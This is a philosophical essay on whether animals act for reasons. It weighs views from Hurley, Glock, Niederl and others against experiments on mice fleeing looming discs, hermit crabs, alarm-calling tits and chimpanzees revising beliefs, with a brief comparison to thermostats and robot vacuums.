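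Nagase thinks that conceptual control comes in degrees, depending on how far a creature can use what it knows in one area to improve what it does in another. His example is bees, which navigate flexibly outside the hive by the sun and gravity, and find their way inside it by smell. But they cannot combine the two abilities to plan a better route through the hive to a point outside. Nagase concludes that bees have something like two concepts of space where people have one, and that this is a difference of degree.

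However, the bees do not obviously meet his own standard for a conceptual capacity, because the navigation he describes shows only that they use an ability flexibly, not that they improve it. He also follows Gilbert Ryle in distinguishing drill from intelligent training, and says that the radiologist did not become an expert by drill alone. An animal that gets better at avoiding hawks after several narrow escapes may have had only the equivalent of drill. It would be better evidence if an animal learned something about hawks in one setting, such as where they perch, and used it in another to choose a safer path.

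According to Nagase, language greatly extends this sort of integration, because people can label the patterns they notice, apply the labels anywhere and pass them on. But he thinks its deepest contribution is ethical, because people who share a language can ask one another for reasons, correct one another and hold one another responsible. Hofmann similarly suggests that the ability to recognise one's reasons may matter for accountability rather than for responding rationally. On that view, a soldier who deserts his post may have to answer for treating the danger as reason enough, while a mouse that abandons its young to a weasel does not, even if both ran because of the danger.

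## Reasons for creatures with limited concepts

If recognising one's reasons matters mainly for accountability, an animal that cannot recognise its reasons may still act for reasons. Hurley (2003) argued in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* that an animal may act for reasons even if it cannot apply what it knows from one kind of situation to another, an ability she regarded as the mark of full concepts.

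Hurley thought philosophers had missed this possibility because they usually start from reasons for belief. She granted that someone who concludes from the thinness of the ice that it will break probably needs concepts of ice and thinness. But she held that a reason to do something is not a reason to believe that one should do it. A thirsty animal can have a good reason to go to the water and a good reason to stay away, and both remain good reasons whatever it does. That would be hard to understand if each were only evidence about what the animal should do. So even if reasons for belief require concepts, reasons for action might not.

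### Islands of rationality

Hurley's simplest example is a hypothetical monkey that sees that A dominates B and that B dominates C. It has never seen A and C together, but it works out that A dominates C and uses this in pursuing various goals. The same monkey may be unable to work out that one tree has more fruit than another by comparing each with a third. Natural selection might have produced the ability only where it was most valuable, in dealings with other monkeys. The monkey would then have reasons within one domain, or "island", but be unable to make the same kind of inference in another.

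Hurley also discusses a real chimpanzee, Sheba, whom Sarah Boysen tested with two dishes of sweets. Whichever dish Sheba indicated went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the remaining dish. She kept indicating the larger amount and so kept getting the smaller. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba already knew, and Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba went back to indicating the larger amount.

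Hurley suggests that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that she did not have when she was looking at sweets. But perhaps she already had the reason and couldn't stop herself from reaching for the bigger pile. In a later experiment, Boysen's group offered five chimpanzees a choice between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If self-control were the problem, this choice should have been especially hard, because the sweets were tempting and the numeral was not. Three of the five did as well as they had with two numerals, which favours Hurley's reading, but the other two did no better than chance.

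### Holism and the possibility of mistake

Hurley thinks two requirements must hold for a reason to be the animal's own, and not just part of a causal account of its nervous system.

The first is *holism*, which requires that what the animal does depend on its ends and its information together, so that different means can serve the same end and the same means can serve different ends. Much learned behaviour fails this test. A rat that has learned where food arrives will keep approaching that place even if experimenters withhold the food whenever it approaches, so it is evidently not approaching *in order to* get food. Rats do press a lever less once pressing no longer brings food. But if sugar has been paired with nausea, they immediately approach it less while still pressing the lever for it until they have encountered the sugar again. Hurley concludes that flexibility is not all or nothing.

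Holism doesn't require full concepts because an animal can use a piece of information as a whole. A rat that connects pressing a lever with food can use that connection when it wants food and ignore it when it doesn't. It doesn't need to be able to separate the information into parts and use them in thoughts about something else.

Hurley also requires that the animal be able to make mistakes. There must be a difference between doing the wrong thing for one reason and doing the right thing for another. She grants that making mistakes requires some generality, since a mistake is a failure to go on in the same way, but she sees no reason to think it requires the unrestricted generality of full concepts.

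Concepts also don't explain how mistakes are possible. Suppose a person draws transitive inferences about people but not about objects. He may have misapplied the rule of transitivity, or he may have correctly followed a narrower rule that covers only social cases, which Hurley calls "stransitivity". Saul Kripke raised this kind of problem for speakers of a language, and it is no easier to solve for them than for monkeys. Hurley thinks the solution must involve something outside the agent, such as the evolved functions of its behaviour.

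This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that concepts alone solve the problem. It is less effective against someone who thinks that correction by other people solves it, because most animals have nobody to correct them in this way. Hurley accepts that culture supplies a richer standard than biology. She thinks the biological standard is enough for acting for a reason, but admits that she has no conclusive argument for this.

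### A warthog at the waterhole

Imagine a warthog that drinks every evening at a waterhole where lions hunt. When a lion is on the near bank, she goes round to the far one. If there are lions on both banks, she waits in the thorn bushes or drinks from a puddle. If she is hardly thirsty, she goes home. She sometimes takes the same detour when there are no lions, because good roots grow along it. But near her den she ignores lions and trots right past them.

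At the waterhole, the warthog seems to satisfy holism. She can also make mistakes. Going the long way round because of a tawny log is a mistake if she is avoiding lions, but not if she is avoiding lion-coloured things. On Hurley's view, the function of her caution helps to settle which she is avoiding. This points to lions, since avoiding tawny logs does not help warthogs survive.

Her behaviour at the den may be a failure to apply the rule "avoid lions", or it may be a correct application of the rule "avoid lions at waterholes". If her caution exists to keep her from being eaten, then walking past the lion is a failure, even though she can't connect this lion with the ones she avoids at waterholes.

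The animal's behaviour at the den may have other explanations, however. A lion may be less dangerous there because she can dive underground, in which case ignoring it is sensible. She may be taking a risk for piglets inside. Or, like Sheba on the less flattering interpretation, she may have a reason to stay away but be unable to resist running home. Her behaviour shows that her reason is limited to the waterhole only if the lion is just as likely to catch her at the den and neither piglets nor an irresistible urge explains what she does.

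Several changes at the waterhole would help to distinguish a reason that is bound to this setting from a fixed reaction to lions.

| Change at the waterhole | Fixed reaction | Bounded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running from the lion in view has repeatedly led her towards a second one in the reeds | She keeps running the same way | She learns to stand still or leave by another route |
| A flood cuts off the path to the far bank | She tries the usual path anyway | She waits, or drinks somewhere else |
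| The lion is behind a strong fence, and she has learned that it holds | She reacts as before | She drinks, but stays away from lions outside the fence |
| She comes to a waterhole she has never seen before | She reacts only if the familiar cues are there | She is careful about lions from the first evening |

The running case corresponds to the rat's vanishing food, because in both the response defeats its own purpose. The unfamiliar waterhole matters because Hurley thinks an animal can act for a reason only if it can generalise that reason to some extent. A warthog that was careful only beside one particular tree would hardly meet this condition. The results could well be mixed, as they were with the rats, and then there may be no sharp answer to whether the animal acts for a reason.

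Someone could argue that the warthog has a rudimentary concept of a lion, or of danger, that she can apply only near water. Hurley regards this as a difference in terminology. Whether we say that the warthog has no concepts or only limited ones, she has a reason at the waterhole that she cannot use at home.

### Glock on reasons as facts

Hans-Johann Glock reaches a similar conclusion in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019) by treating reasons as "objective conditions" rather than states of mind. If a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining and someone asks for her reason, she mentions the rain, not her belief about it. On this view, the warthog can be aware of her reason just by being aware of the lion, without knowing anything about her own mind.

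Niederl explains that Glock requires more than awareness of a fact for an animal to act on it. The animal must be able to respond to the same stimulus in different ways, as a dog does when it learns not to attack strangers. Its information must also be separate from its desires. Leopard frogs are said to snap at any dark spot in view, whether or not it is a fly and whether or not they are hungry, and Glock does not count this as action. A pig that looks for mud only when it wants to wallow does act. It uses information to reach a goal, so it acts with an intention, and Glock thinks that is enough for acting for a reason.

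Some say that nobody can act in the light of a reason without being able to reflect on it. Glock replies that nobody could learn to reflect on their reasons unless they already had some. This seems right if reflection needs something to reflect on. But an opponent could hold, as Rorty did about children, that having reasons and being able to think about them begin at the same time.

Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, objects to an earlier version of Glock's argument. An agent who hasn't noticed a lion won't act because of it, so Glock has to say that agents act in the light of the facts *as they see them*. Keil thinks this brings Glock's view very close to the one Glock rejects, on which reasons depend on what the agent believes. Keil argues that facts simply exist, and become reasons only when someone adopts them as reasons. An animal cannot do this, he says, because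 it takes no part in giving and asking for reasons.

Keil's claim is too strong when applied to normative reasons. The unnoticed gas leak was a reason for the tenant to leave even though she had not adopted it as one. But he is right that calling motivating reasons facts doesn't settle much. Everyone can agree that the lion is what matters to the warthog and still disagree about what it takes to act in light of the lion's presence.

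### Alvarez's doubts and Niederl's replies

Maria Alvarez also thinks that reasons are facts rather than states of mind, but she doubts that animals act for them. According to Niederl and Virányi, she holds that responding to a fact as a reason takes "normative or axiological thinking", which is thought about what counts in favour of what, or about what is good. She also sees no way to tell whether an animal responds to a fact *as favouring* something or merely to the fact.

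Niederl, in *Why did the chicken really cross the road?*, divides the problem in two. On his analysis, a fact is an agent's motivating reason for doing something if and only if:

- the fact appears to the agent to favour doing it, and
- the agent does it in the light of that fact.

Alvarez doubts that animals meet the condition about favouring, because facts have the structure of propositions and most animals presumably cannot grasp propositions. Niederl replies that reasons could be states of affairs, which are less finely divided than propositions. "A lion is on the bank" and "the animal that ate my sister is on the bank" are different propositions even if they are about the same lion. The warthog may be aware of the lion's presence without having a thought that is definitely one or the other.

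He also argues that some animals respond to relations of favouring. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, hold that some animals can respond to evidence that a source of information is unreliable. Such evidence changes how far the source favours a belief, so an animal that responds to it seems to be sensitive to the favouring relation. But Niederl's own paper with Zsófia Virányi weakens this support. In the studies that Melis and Monsó cite, the animals learned that a source was unreliable because it repeatedly let them down, so they may simply have formed a bad association with it.

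Niederl and Virányi propose a better test. An animal chooses between an opaque tunnel and a see-through one, both leading to food. The opaque walls give it a reason to prefer that tunnel only when a competitor is watching. The experimenters would teach the animal about the food, the walls and the competitor in separate lessons, then see which tunnel it chose the first time all three mattered together. For the warthog, tall reeds beside one path could serve as the opaque walls. If she had learned about the reeds and the lions separately, and took the hidden path on the first evening that a lion was watching, an old association between reeds and safety could not explain her choice.

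The philosopher John Hyman takes acting "in the light of" a fact to mean being guided by it, which may seem too much to expect of an animal. Niederl finds that the only explicit analyses of the phrase require just that the fact can explain the action *as the agent's reason*. He thinks an animal's action can be explained in this way if the animal can act on what appears to it to favour the action.

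This makes the condition easier to meet, but it uses the notion it was supposed to explain. We wanted to know what makes the lion the warthog's reason for going round, and not merely a cause of it. Saying that the lion explains her action as her reason doesn't tell us. The account therefore depends almost entirely on the other condition, that the lion appears to her to count in favour of the longer path.

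Niederl's earlier paper suggests how little a creature might need in order to treat something as a reason. He imagines a chimpanzee, Ruth, who picks a particular tool because she has seen termites. The termites make the tool look good to her, and she could point to them if another chimpanzee were puzzled by her choice. If she pointed only when somebody seemed puzzled, that would be impressive evidence that she regarded the termites as what made the tool attractive. Without the pointing, we know only that they made it attractive to her.

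### A cat in a burning building

A cat called Scarlett brought her five kittens out of a burning building. When the fire department arrived, burns had sealed her eyelids and she was tending to the kittens blind. Borchert and Dewey's *In Praise of Animals* compares her with Angel, a woman who suffered third-degree burns when she went back into her burning house for her third child. The paper argues that if Angel is praiseworthy, so is Scarlett.

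They rely on a popular account of praise, on which someone is praiseworthy for a right action if they did it for the reasons that make it right. Nomy Arpaly supports such an account with the example of Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and thinks himself weak for not doing so. He is still praiseworthy because he responds to Jim's humanity and their friendship, so a person can deserve praise for an action without seeing it as right.

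This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to praise Huck but not Scarlett. If praise requires the thought that one is acting rightly, it excludes Huck. If it requires only sensitivity to what makes the action right, it seems to include Scarlett, since the harm that threatened her kittens both moved her and made the rescue right. Borchert and Dewey also reject the suggestion that Angel differs because she *could* have acted from a thought about duty. Like Hofmann, they think that what matters is what she actually did. (They add that being praiseworthy is one thing and being a suitable target of praise is another, so nobody need start putting animals on trial.)

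Huck lacks the thought that he is doing right, but he has plenty of thoughts about Jim and can use them in conversations, plans and regrets. One could therefore take a middle position, requiring concepts of the features that make an action right but not the concept of rightness. Arpaly herself doubts that a dog can grasp or even track such things as friendship or respect for persons. Borchert and Dewey reply that an animal can at least track pain, which is morally important enough. That is a good answer if tracking pain means representing it and acting because of it. But if it only means reacting to mewing, then Scarlett did not respond to the danger to her kittens.

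We can't tell from the story which it was. Borchert and Dewey acknowledge that nobody saw the rescue at first hand, and they use it as an illustration, not as evidence. They call it empty to say that Scarlett acted from instinct, because her response was complex and the situation was new to her. But cats often carry their kittens from place to place, and a cat can repeat an old routine in a new setting. It would be better evidence if she had taken the kittens away from the fire by whichever exit was safe, and had left them alone when the fire didn't threaten them.

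Borchert and Dewey think that when both explanations fit the evidence, we should choose the one that makes better sense of the animal's behaviour, as we do with people. Niederl and Virányi endorse neither explanation until the evidence favours one. Their policy seems safer here, because interpreting a cat charitably is a reasonable way to begin but cannot show that she had the reason we attribute to her.

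### Thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners

Charity also raises a difficulty about machines, because a thermostat's behavior is easy to make sense of. A heating and cooling thermostat set to 20 degrees warms a cold room and cools a hot one, so it uses different means to the same end. It can also use the same means for different ends, since a burst of heat can serve a target of 18 degrees or 22. Hurley accepts that this is a simple form of holism. She excludes the thermostat on the ground that nothing in its workings makes it mistaken in pursuing one target rather than successful in pursuing another.

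But a thermostat also has a function, given to it by its designers, and it is faulty if it heats the room to 30 degrees when set to 20. If having a function makes it possible for warthogs to make mistakes, it is not obvious why the same isn't true of thermostats. Hurley's full answer is that the system must be complex as well as have a function. For example, it might predict the effects of what it is about to do, simulate alternatives, trade one goal against another, or use one control system to set the goals of another. Household thermostats lack these abilities, but an ordinary computer program can have all of them.

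A robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case. It can go around the top of a staircase on either side, and it stops cleaning to recharge when its battery is low. If its sensor registers a black rug as a drop, that counts as an error because the sensor is meant to detect drops. Yet few people would say that the danger of falling is the robot's reason for turning away.

Hurley cannot exclude it for lacking consciousness, since she allows reasons that are not conscious, and she does not require any particular inner organisation. *Folk Psychology Under Stress* (2003), Peter Godfrey-Smith's commentary on her article, points out that her framework is tied to an unresolved debate about whether everyday psychological terms are meant to pick out parts of the mind's causal organisation. Hurley answers that an animal could be rational even if its brain were an "inscrutable bowl of spaghetti". She dismisses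 worries about look-up tables, which store a ready-made response for every situation, as biologically irrelevant. Such tables probably are irrelevant to warthogs, but a programmer could write one for a machine that faces only a few hundred situations.

The other accounts have similar trouble. A thermostat's temperature reading is separate from its setting, much as Glock wants information to be separate from desire. The cold explains why the heating came on, so the thermostat fails Niederl's analysis only if we already know that the cold was not its *reason*. Keil mocks such generous standards by saying that a car's navigation system surely knows things, if we forget that knowledge has anything to do with justified true belief.

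Borchert and Dewey exclude a rescue robot because a human being steers it or has programmed it. Steering is a good ground for exclusion, because the reasons then belong to the person at the controls. Programming is a weaker ground, because the programmer may not be involved when the robot goes into the fire. Natural selection shaped Scarlett in a similar way, and her reasons were still her own.

Asking what simple machines represent can rule them out as treating danger as a reason. The vacuum cleaner's sensor responds to a missing reflection from the floor. Fire and water do not put it in the same state, but a staircase does, even if a thick mattress at the bottom would cushion a fall. At most, the machine turns away because of a drop, not because of danger. This test does not favour animals over machines, since it would also exclude a warthog that merely reacted to tawny shapes.

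A more sophisticated program might pass that test too. Glock can still exclude it, because he defines behaviour as activity that aims at satisfying *needs*, and a vacuum cleaner arguably has none, even when its battery is low. But then machines are excluded because they lack needs, however flexible they are and however many mistakes they can make.

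## How animals respond to threats

One of a mouse's most urgent needs is to avoid being eaten. A few fixed reactions could meet that need, so having it doesn't show that mice take hawks to be dangerous. Neuroscientists now know in some detail what happens when a dark shape expands above a mouse. Only part of the mouse's response looks very much like a fixed reaction.

### Mice under a spreading disc

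Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time into a box with a computer screen over most of the top and an opaque nest in one corner. The screen stayed grey for ten minutes. Then a black disc appeared directly above the mouse and grew to ten times its original width in a quarter of a second. The display repeated this fifteen times. Most of the first ten mice ran to the nest, and the others froze. Three had begun to run before the disc finished growing, although none of them had seen an expanding disc before.

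Yilmaz and Meister varied the display in further groups of ten mice. No mouse fled within a second from a white disc that grew, a white disc that shrank, or a disc that darkened without growing. A black disc growing on a screen beneath the floor had no effect either. A disc that grew ten times more slowly than the most effective one did not make the mice run quickly.

Yilmaz and Meister call the response an "essential reflex", as reliable as the pupil narrowing in bright light, and suggest that a dedicated group of cells in the retina may start it. This is the simplest explanation, and the mice's response to the white disc supports it. A growing white disc is as good a sign of something about to land on the mouse as a growing black one, so an animal that represented an attack as such might be expected to run from both. But nearly everything overhead looks dark against a bright sky, so a mouse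 might need a dark edge to notice a threat and still represent it as a threat once noticed.

The reaction also varied more than a reflex usually does. The laboratory moved during the study. The mice at Harvard always fled, but some of those at the California Institute of Technology froze. Yilmaz and Meister suspect that differences in housing affected the animals' internal state.

### From evidence to escape

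Signals from the retina travel to the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain that also processes sounds. In *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2019) explain that some of its deeper cells seem to become more active as a threat becomes more conspicuous. These cells drive others in the dorsal periaqueductal grey, another part of the midbrain, and a mouse runs when activity there passes a threshold.

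*Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* models the process as a leaky accumulation of evidence. Suppose a faint disc adds 2 units of evidence every tenth of a second, while a fifth of whatever has already built up drains away. The total can never rise above 10, because at that level the drain removes as much as the disc adds. If the threshold is 12, the mouse will not run however long the disc lasts. A darker disc that adds 4 units each time takes the total past 12 in half a second. (The numbers are invented, and the real model includes random noise, so that the same disc sometimes makes a mouse run and sometimes doesn't.)

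Tiago Branco's group at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London separated detecting a threat from deciding to run by silencing two brain areas in mice. With the superior colliculus silenced, the mice showed no defensive response in most trials. With the periaqueductal grey silenced, they froze instead of running, so they had evidently still detected the threat.

More recently, Yaara Lefler and others in the group recorded from single cells in the periaqueductal grey while mice escaped. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026), these cells are quiet while a mouse explores, but need thousands of times less input to fire than cells elsewhere in the brain. Whether the mouse ran depended on how many cells fired, not on how strongly any one cell fired. The response was the same whether the mouse saw or heard the threat.

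A state that very different cues can produce is a better candidate for representing danger than one that responds only to dark patches. But different cues can also trigger the same response without anything representing danger, just as two doorbells can ring the same chime. The cells in the periaqueductal grey seem to work this way. They discard information about what the threat is and turn the rest into a command to run. The superior colliculus looks more promising because its activity can lead to freezing as well as running, but its cells process sights and sounds separately. So neither region clearly contains one state that all threats produce and that the mouse can use in several ways.

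An animal that doesn't run may still have detected the danger. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, compared two closely related deer mice, one from dense vegetation and one from open fields. Under a disc of intermediate contrast, 24 of 25 dense-vegetation mice escaped, but only 6 of 28 open-field mice did, and most of the open-field mice froze. A threatening sound produced a similar difference. Recordings from the surface of the superior colliculus showed that both species were equally sensitive to contrast. Baier and colleagues traced the difference to the periaqueductal grey, where artificially stimulating the cells made the dense-vegetation mice speed up but not the open-field mice. Evolution seems to have changed how the open-field mice respond to a threat without changing their ability to see it.

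### Knowing where the shelter is

Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, tested whether mice run away from a threat or towards safety. They used a round arena with twenty identical holes, only one of which led to a shelter, and gave the mice seven minutes to find it. When a dark spot then spread overhead, the mice began to respond within about a fifth of a second. They turned their heads towards the shelter and ran almost straight to it, even when that meant running towards the spot.

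In experiments by Vale and colleagues, mice fleeing a threat ran to a place they remembered. When the researchers rotated the outer part of the arena, along with the shelter and nearby landmarks, the mice ran to where the shelter had been. When they removed a shelter from the middle of the arena, the mice ran to the middle and stopped there, although mice normally avoid open space. A single visit to the shelter, in one case only 18 seconds long, was enough for an accurate escape. A mouse can keep track of the way home as it explores, before any threat appears, so a fast escape does not show that the response is simple.

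Knowledge of a shelter also affected whether the mice ran at all. When Vale and colleagues closed the hole and let the mice discover this, a spot overhead made them freeze in 71 per cent of trials and flee in only 11 per cent. They fled again once the hole was open. Mice already in the shelter ran only 6 per cent of the time when they heard a sound that made every mouse in the open run for shelter.

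These results rule out a fixed link between the dark spot and a movement. They also partly satisfy Hurley's requirement that an animal's actions depend on its goals and information together. A mouse that runs to an empty place is mistaken about where safety is.

The mouse's behavior can still be explained without assuming that it represents danger. The mouse might follow a rule: *when something dark spreads overhead, run to the stored place, and if no place is stored, freeze*. Learning supplies the stored place, and the mouse runs to the wrong spot when that memory is out of date. On this explanation, the mouse represents an absent shelter but not an absent threat. Its calm inside the shelter is equally ambiguous, because it had nowhere safer to go.

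Mice also learn to ignore discs that never hurt them. Evans and colleagues point out that behaviour sometimes cannot show whether an animal now classifies the stimulus as harmless or still classifies it as a threat but no longer acts on it. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* suggests that this learning may weaken the visual pathway while leaving threatening sounds as effective as before. That would make the learning selective, but ordinary habituation can be selective in the same way. A better test would give the mouse a reason to discount the disc, for example by letting it discover a strong transparent roof over half of the arena. If the mouse then stayed calm the first time it saw a disc from under the roof, it could not simply have grown used to discs there.

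### What fleeing costs

An animal that ran from every predator as soon as it saw one would hardly eat. In 1986 Ronald Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill proposed that an animal often notices a predator well before it flees, and goes on feeding until the risk of staying equals what it would lose by leaving. This challenged the habit of assuming that an animal flees as soon as it notices the predator.

Suppose a chipmunk is eating acorns near her burrow when a fox walks towards her. If she leaves, she loses 6 units of food. If she stays, she risks being caught, and the risk rises as the fox approaches. Suppose this risk, measured in the same units, equals 120 divided by the fox's distance in metres. When the fox is 40 metres away, the risk is 3 units, so she should keep eating. At 20 metres it is 6, and she should run. The distance at which she should run changes if the acorns are better or if she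 is so far from the burrow that the risk doubles.

| | Leaving costs 6 | Leaving costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Near the burrow (risk 120 ÷ distance) | Flees at 20 m | Flees at 10 m |
| Far from the burrow (risk 240 ÷ distance) | Flees at 40 m | Flees at 20 m |

Field studies support the general pattern. The distance at which squirrels start to flee, for example, depends on how far they are from a refuge. But the model describes what would benefit an animal, not how the animal does it. The chipmunk could get much the same results by running when the fox looks a certain size, with a different size for each kind of meal. To find out whether she weighs the danger of staying against what she would lose by leaving, an experimenter would have to change one of them in a way that no built-in rule covers, such as by teaching her that a particular feeder locks for the day whenever she leaves it.

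*Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* describes a laboratory experiment that varied both the threat and the reward. Mice left a nest and walked along an arena that had sugar water, plain water or nothing at the far end, and a disc expanded overhead as they approached. During the first few trials, their responses depended mainly on the disc's contrast. Later, when the disc was faint, mice showed fewer defensive responses if sugar water was available, as the economic model predicts. When the disc was dark, however, sugar water made them more likely to flee at once. The paper's explanation is that a valuable reward in a dangerous place makes mice more vigilant. This may be right, but the groups contained only 8 to 13 mice, and if a better reward can make an animal either bolder or more timid, almost any result is easy to explain as weighing the threat against the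 reward.

#### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell and is very vulnerable outside it. Appel and Elwood fitted shells with wires and shocked the crabs inside at increasing voltages. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* reports that crabs in a species of shell they like left it at 17.7 volts on average, compared with 14.99 volts for crabs in a shell they like less. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, the kind of shell did not affect the voltage at which the crabs first flinched. It therefore seemed that flinching was a reflex but that leaving depended on what the crab would lose.

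Magee and Elwood (2016), in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, added danger outside the shell. They gave crabs shocks in water that smelled of a predator, of a harmless animal or of nothing. Crabs that smelled a predator were less likely to leave their shells than crabs that smelled nothing or only a little of the harmless animal. The crabs that left did so at about the same voltage in every condition. Magee and Elwood conclude that the crabs trade off avoiding shocks against avoiding predators.

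But a strong smell of the harmless animal also kept crabs in their shells. The simplest explanation of both results is that any strong smell discourages crabs from coming out. Perhaps crabs treat any strong unfamiliar smell as a possible threat, but the experiment can't rule out that the smell merely overwhelms them.

Such experiments also rest on the questionable assumption that a reflex stays the same whatever else the animal needs, so a response that varies must come from a decision. But the tail flip that crayfish use to escape is a standard example of a reflex-like action, and hungry crayfish do it less often in response to a threat overhead. The circuit for one kind of tail flip also becomes less excitable in low-ranking crayfish while they interact with other crayfish. A reflex can therefore vary with the animal's hunger and social situation. When young zebrafish are hungry, more cells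 respond to small objects, so the visual system registers more of what the fish see as possible food. These hungry fish take more risks, but this may be because hunger changes what they see, not because they see a danger and decide that a meal is worth it.

### Tits that look for a snake

In all these experiments, something threatening or unpleasant set off the response, but animals can also act on a threat that is no longer present. After Branco's group had repeatedly shown mice a dark disc in one part of an arena, the mice spent 5 per cent of their time there instead of 35 per cent, and they more often bolted for the shelter when nothing had appeared. The mice may have remembered the danger, or they may equally have come to dislike the place, which wouldn't require them to represent anything that could happen to them there.

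Toshitaka Suzuki's work on Japanese tits comes closer to showing that an animal has a particular threat in mind. These small birds make a "jar" call when they find a snake and a "chicka" call for various other predators. In an experiment reported in *Alarm calls evoke a visual search image of a predator in birds* (2018), Suzuki played recorded calls to wild tits from a speaker on a tree, then moved a stick up the trunk the way a snake climbs.

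Tits that heard the snake call paid close attention to the stick. They took little notice of it after a general alarm call, and they ignored it after the snake call if Suzuki swung it from side to side (National Geographic, 2018). These two comparisons rule out the simplest explanation, that an alarm call makes a bird nervous and a nervous bird inspects anything that moves. Suzuki concludes that the snake call makes the tits picture a snake, and that they use this image to search for one.

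A simpler explanation is that the tits follow a rule that combines two cues: *if you have heard a jar call and see something long creeping along, go and look*. A bird could follow this rule without picturing a snake before it saw the stick. The behaviour of nesting tits makes this explanation less plausible, but doesn't rule it out. *Assessment of predation risk through referential communication in incubating birds* reports that a female sitting on eggs in a nestbox flies out as soon as she hears the jar call for snakes, then gazes at the ground, where a snake would come from. So the call changes where she looks before there is anything to see. When she hears the general call, she usually stays in the box and looks out of the entrance.

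Both responses suit her situation, because a snake can enter the box and eat her along with the eggs, but crows and martens cannot get in. The snake call also prompts different actions in different places, sending one bird out of her nest and another towards a suspicious stick. Responses that vary with what a predator can do to the bird are evidence that she represents the danger as well as the snake. However, natural selection could have built in each pairing of call, place and action separately. The evidence would be stronger if tits that had learned that snakes could not enter a certain box stayed there when they heard the snake call.

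Learning probably plays a part, because coal tits, a different species, also search for snakes when they hear the Japanese tits' call. Kyoto University's *How do birds understand 'foreign' calls?* (2020) describes this as the first evidence that eavesdropping on another animal's alarm can prompt a visual search. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* reports that alarm calls evoked representations of both an object and an emotional state in a bonobo. An emotional element would bring the content of these representations closer to "danger", but the finding comes from one animal.

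### Chimpanzees and the stone in the box

None of this shows an animal asking whether its grounds for fleeing are good. McDowell thinks only creatures with language can ask this, and the best evidence against his view comes from chimpanzees.

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees evidence about where food was hidden. A chimpanzee might first hear something rattle when a researcher shook one box, which is weak evidence of food, and then see food inside a second box, which is strong evidence. In other cases, the strong evidence came first. The chimpanzees generally changed their minds when the new evidence was stronger and kept to their first choice when it was weaker. A formal model of rational belief revision predicts this pattern, but so does the much simpler rule that seeing food always attracts a chimpanzee more than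 hearing a rattle.

Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes trials in which researchers undermined a chimpanzee's evidence about where food was. The chimpanzee heard something rattling in one box and took it for food. When the researcher then pulled out a stone, the chimpanzee would switch to the second box, although there had been less reason to choose it before. The stone is a defeater, meaning information that cancels a reason or shows the evidence for it to be unreliable. The first box could still contain food, but the rattling no longer suggests that it does.

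To check whether the chimpanzees switched just because they were put off by an inedible object, the researchers sometimes took a leaf out of the box, which is equally inedible but could not have made the noise. The chimpanzees were then much less likely to switch. They also had not learned from repeated disappointment that the box was unreliable, which is the usual difficulty with earlier studies of defeaters. *Nonverbal Rationality*, for example, found that dogs, pigs and even two-year-old children respond to unreliability without being selective about it.

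Schleihauf and colleagues believe that the chimpanzees evaluate evidence reflectively. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness "means you're really aware why you hold certain beliefs". The chimpanzees' response to the stone doesn't show this awareness. A chimpanzee might reason only that something in the box rattled, that the stone would have rattled, and that there may therefore be no food. This is good causal reasoning, but it doesn't require thinking about evidence or beliefs. Similarly, a detective can drop a suspect after finding another explanation for the footprints without thinking about her own earlier belief.

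If McDowell requires a thinker to consider her reason *as* a reason, the experiment has not shown that chimpanzees do this. But it does show that they can do part of what he reserves for speakers. Without language, the chimpanzees dropped a ground for acting when they found out that it was no good.

#### The missing experiment

The task concerned food and put the chimpanzees in no danger, so we can't assume they would treat evidence of danger the same way. Wrongly dismissing a rustle in the grass could kill a chimpanzee, a far worse result than missing a piece of fruit by wrongly giving up on a box. Fear might also persist after the reason for it has gone, as it does in people who still fear a spider they know is harmless.

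A suitable experiment could offer a chimpanzee a short path and a long path to the same food. The chimpanzee would already have learned that hissing on a path usually means it is about to be sprayed with water, which is unpleasant but harmless. When it hears hissing on the short path and sets off along the long one, the researcher lifts a cover beside the short path to reveal either a leaking bicycle pump, which explains the hiss, or a silent wooden block. A chimpanzee that was assessing its evidence of danger should turn back to the short path much more often after seeing the pump than after seeing the block.

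The experiment would need two further conditions. In one, the chimpanzee would see both the pump and water dripping from the jet's nozzle. It should then stay away, because the water is independent evidence of danger. An animal that the pump had merely reassured would turn back anyway. In the other, the hiss would come from the long path, so the pump beside the short path would not explain it. If chimpanzees responded correctly in every condition on the first attempt, it would be hard to deny that they respond to the strength of their reasons for avoiding a danger, though it would remain open whether they think of them as reasons. If they failed, the cause might be lingering fear rather than an inability to assess evidence, so the researchers would also need to record signs of stress.

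### LeDoux on danger without fear

Joseph LeDoux did much of the research that made the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, famous as the source of fear. According to *Understanding Emotions*, he now regards his phrase "fear system" as a mistake because he thinks "fear" should refer only to the conscious feeling.

*As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux 2022) argues that humans inherited a *defensive survival circuit* from earlier animals. This circuit detects threats and starts the behaviour and bodily changes that help an animal survive them. The paper attributes fear to cognitive circuits in the cortex instead. The ability to detect danger may be older than nervous systems, and perhaps as old as life. Detecting danger in this sense can't be the same as taking something to be dangerous, or bacteria would take things to be dangerous too.

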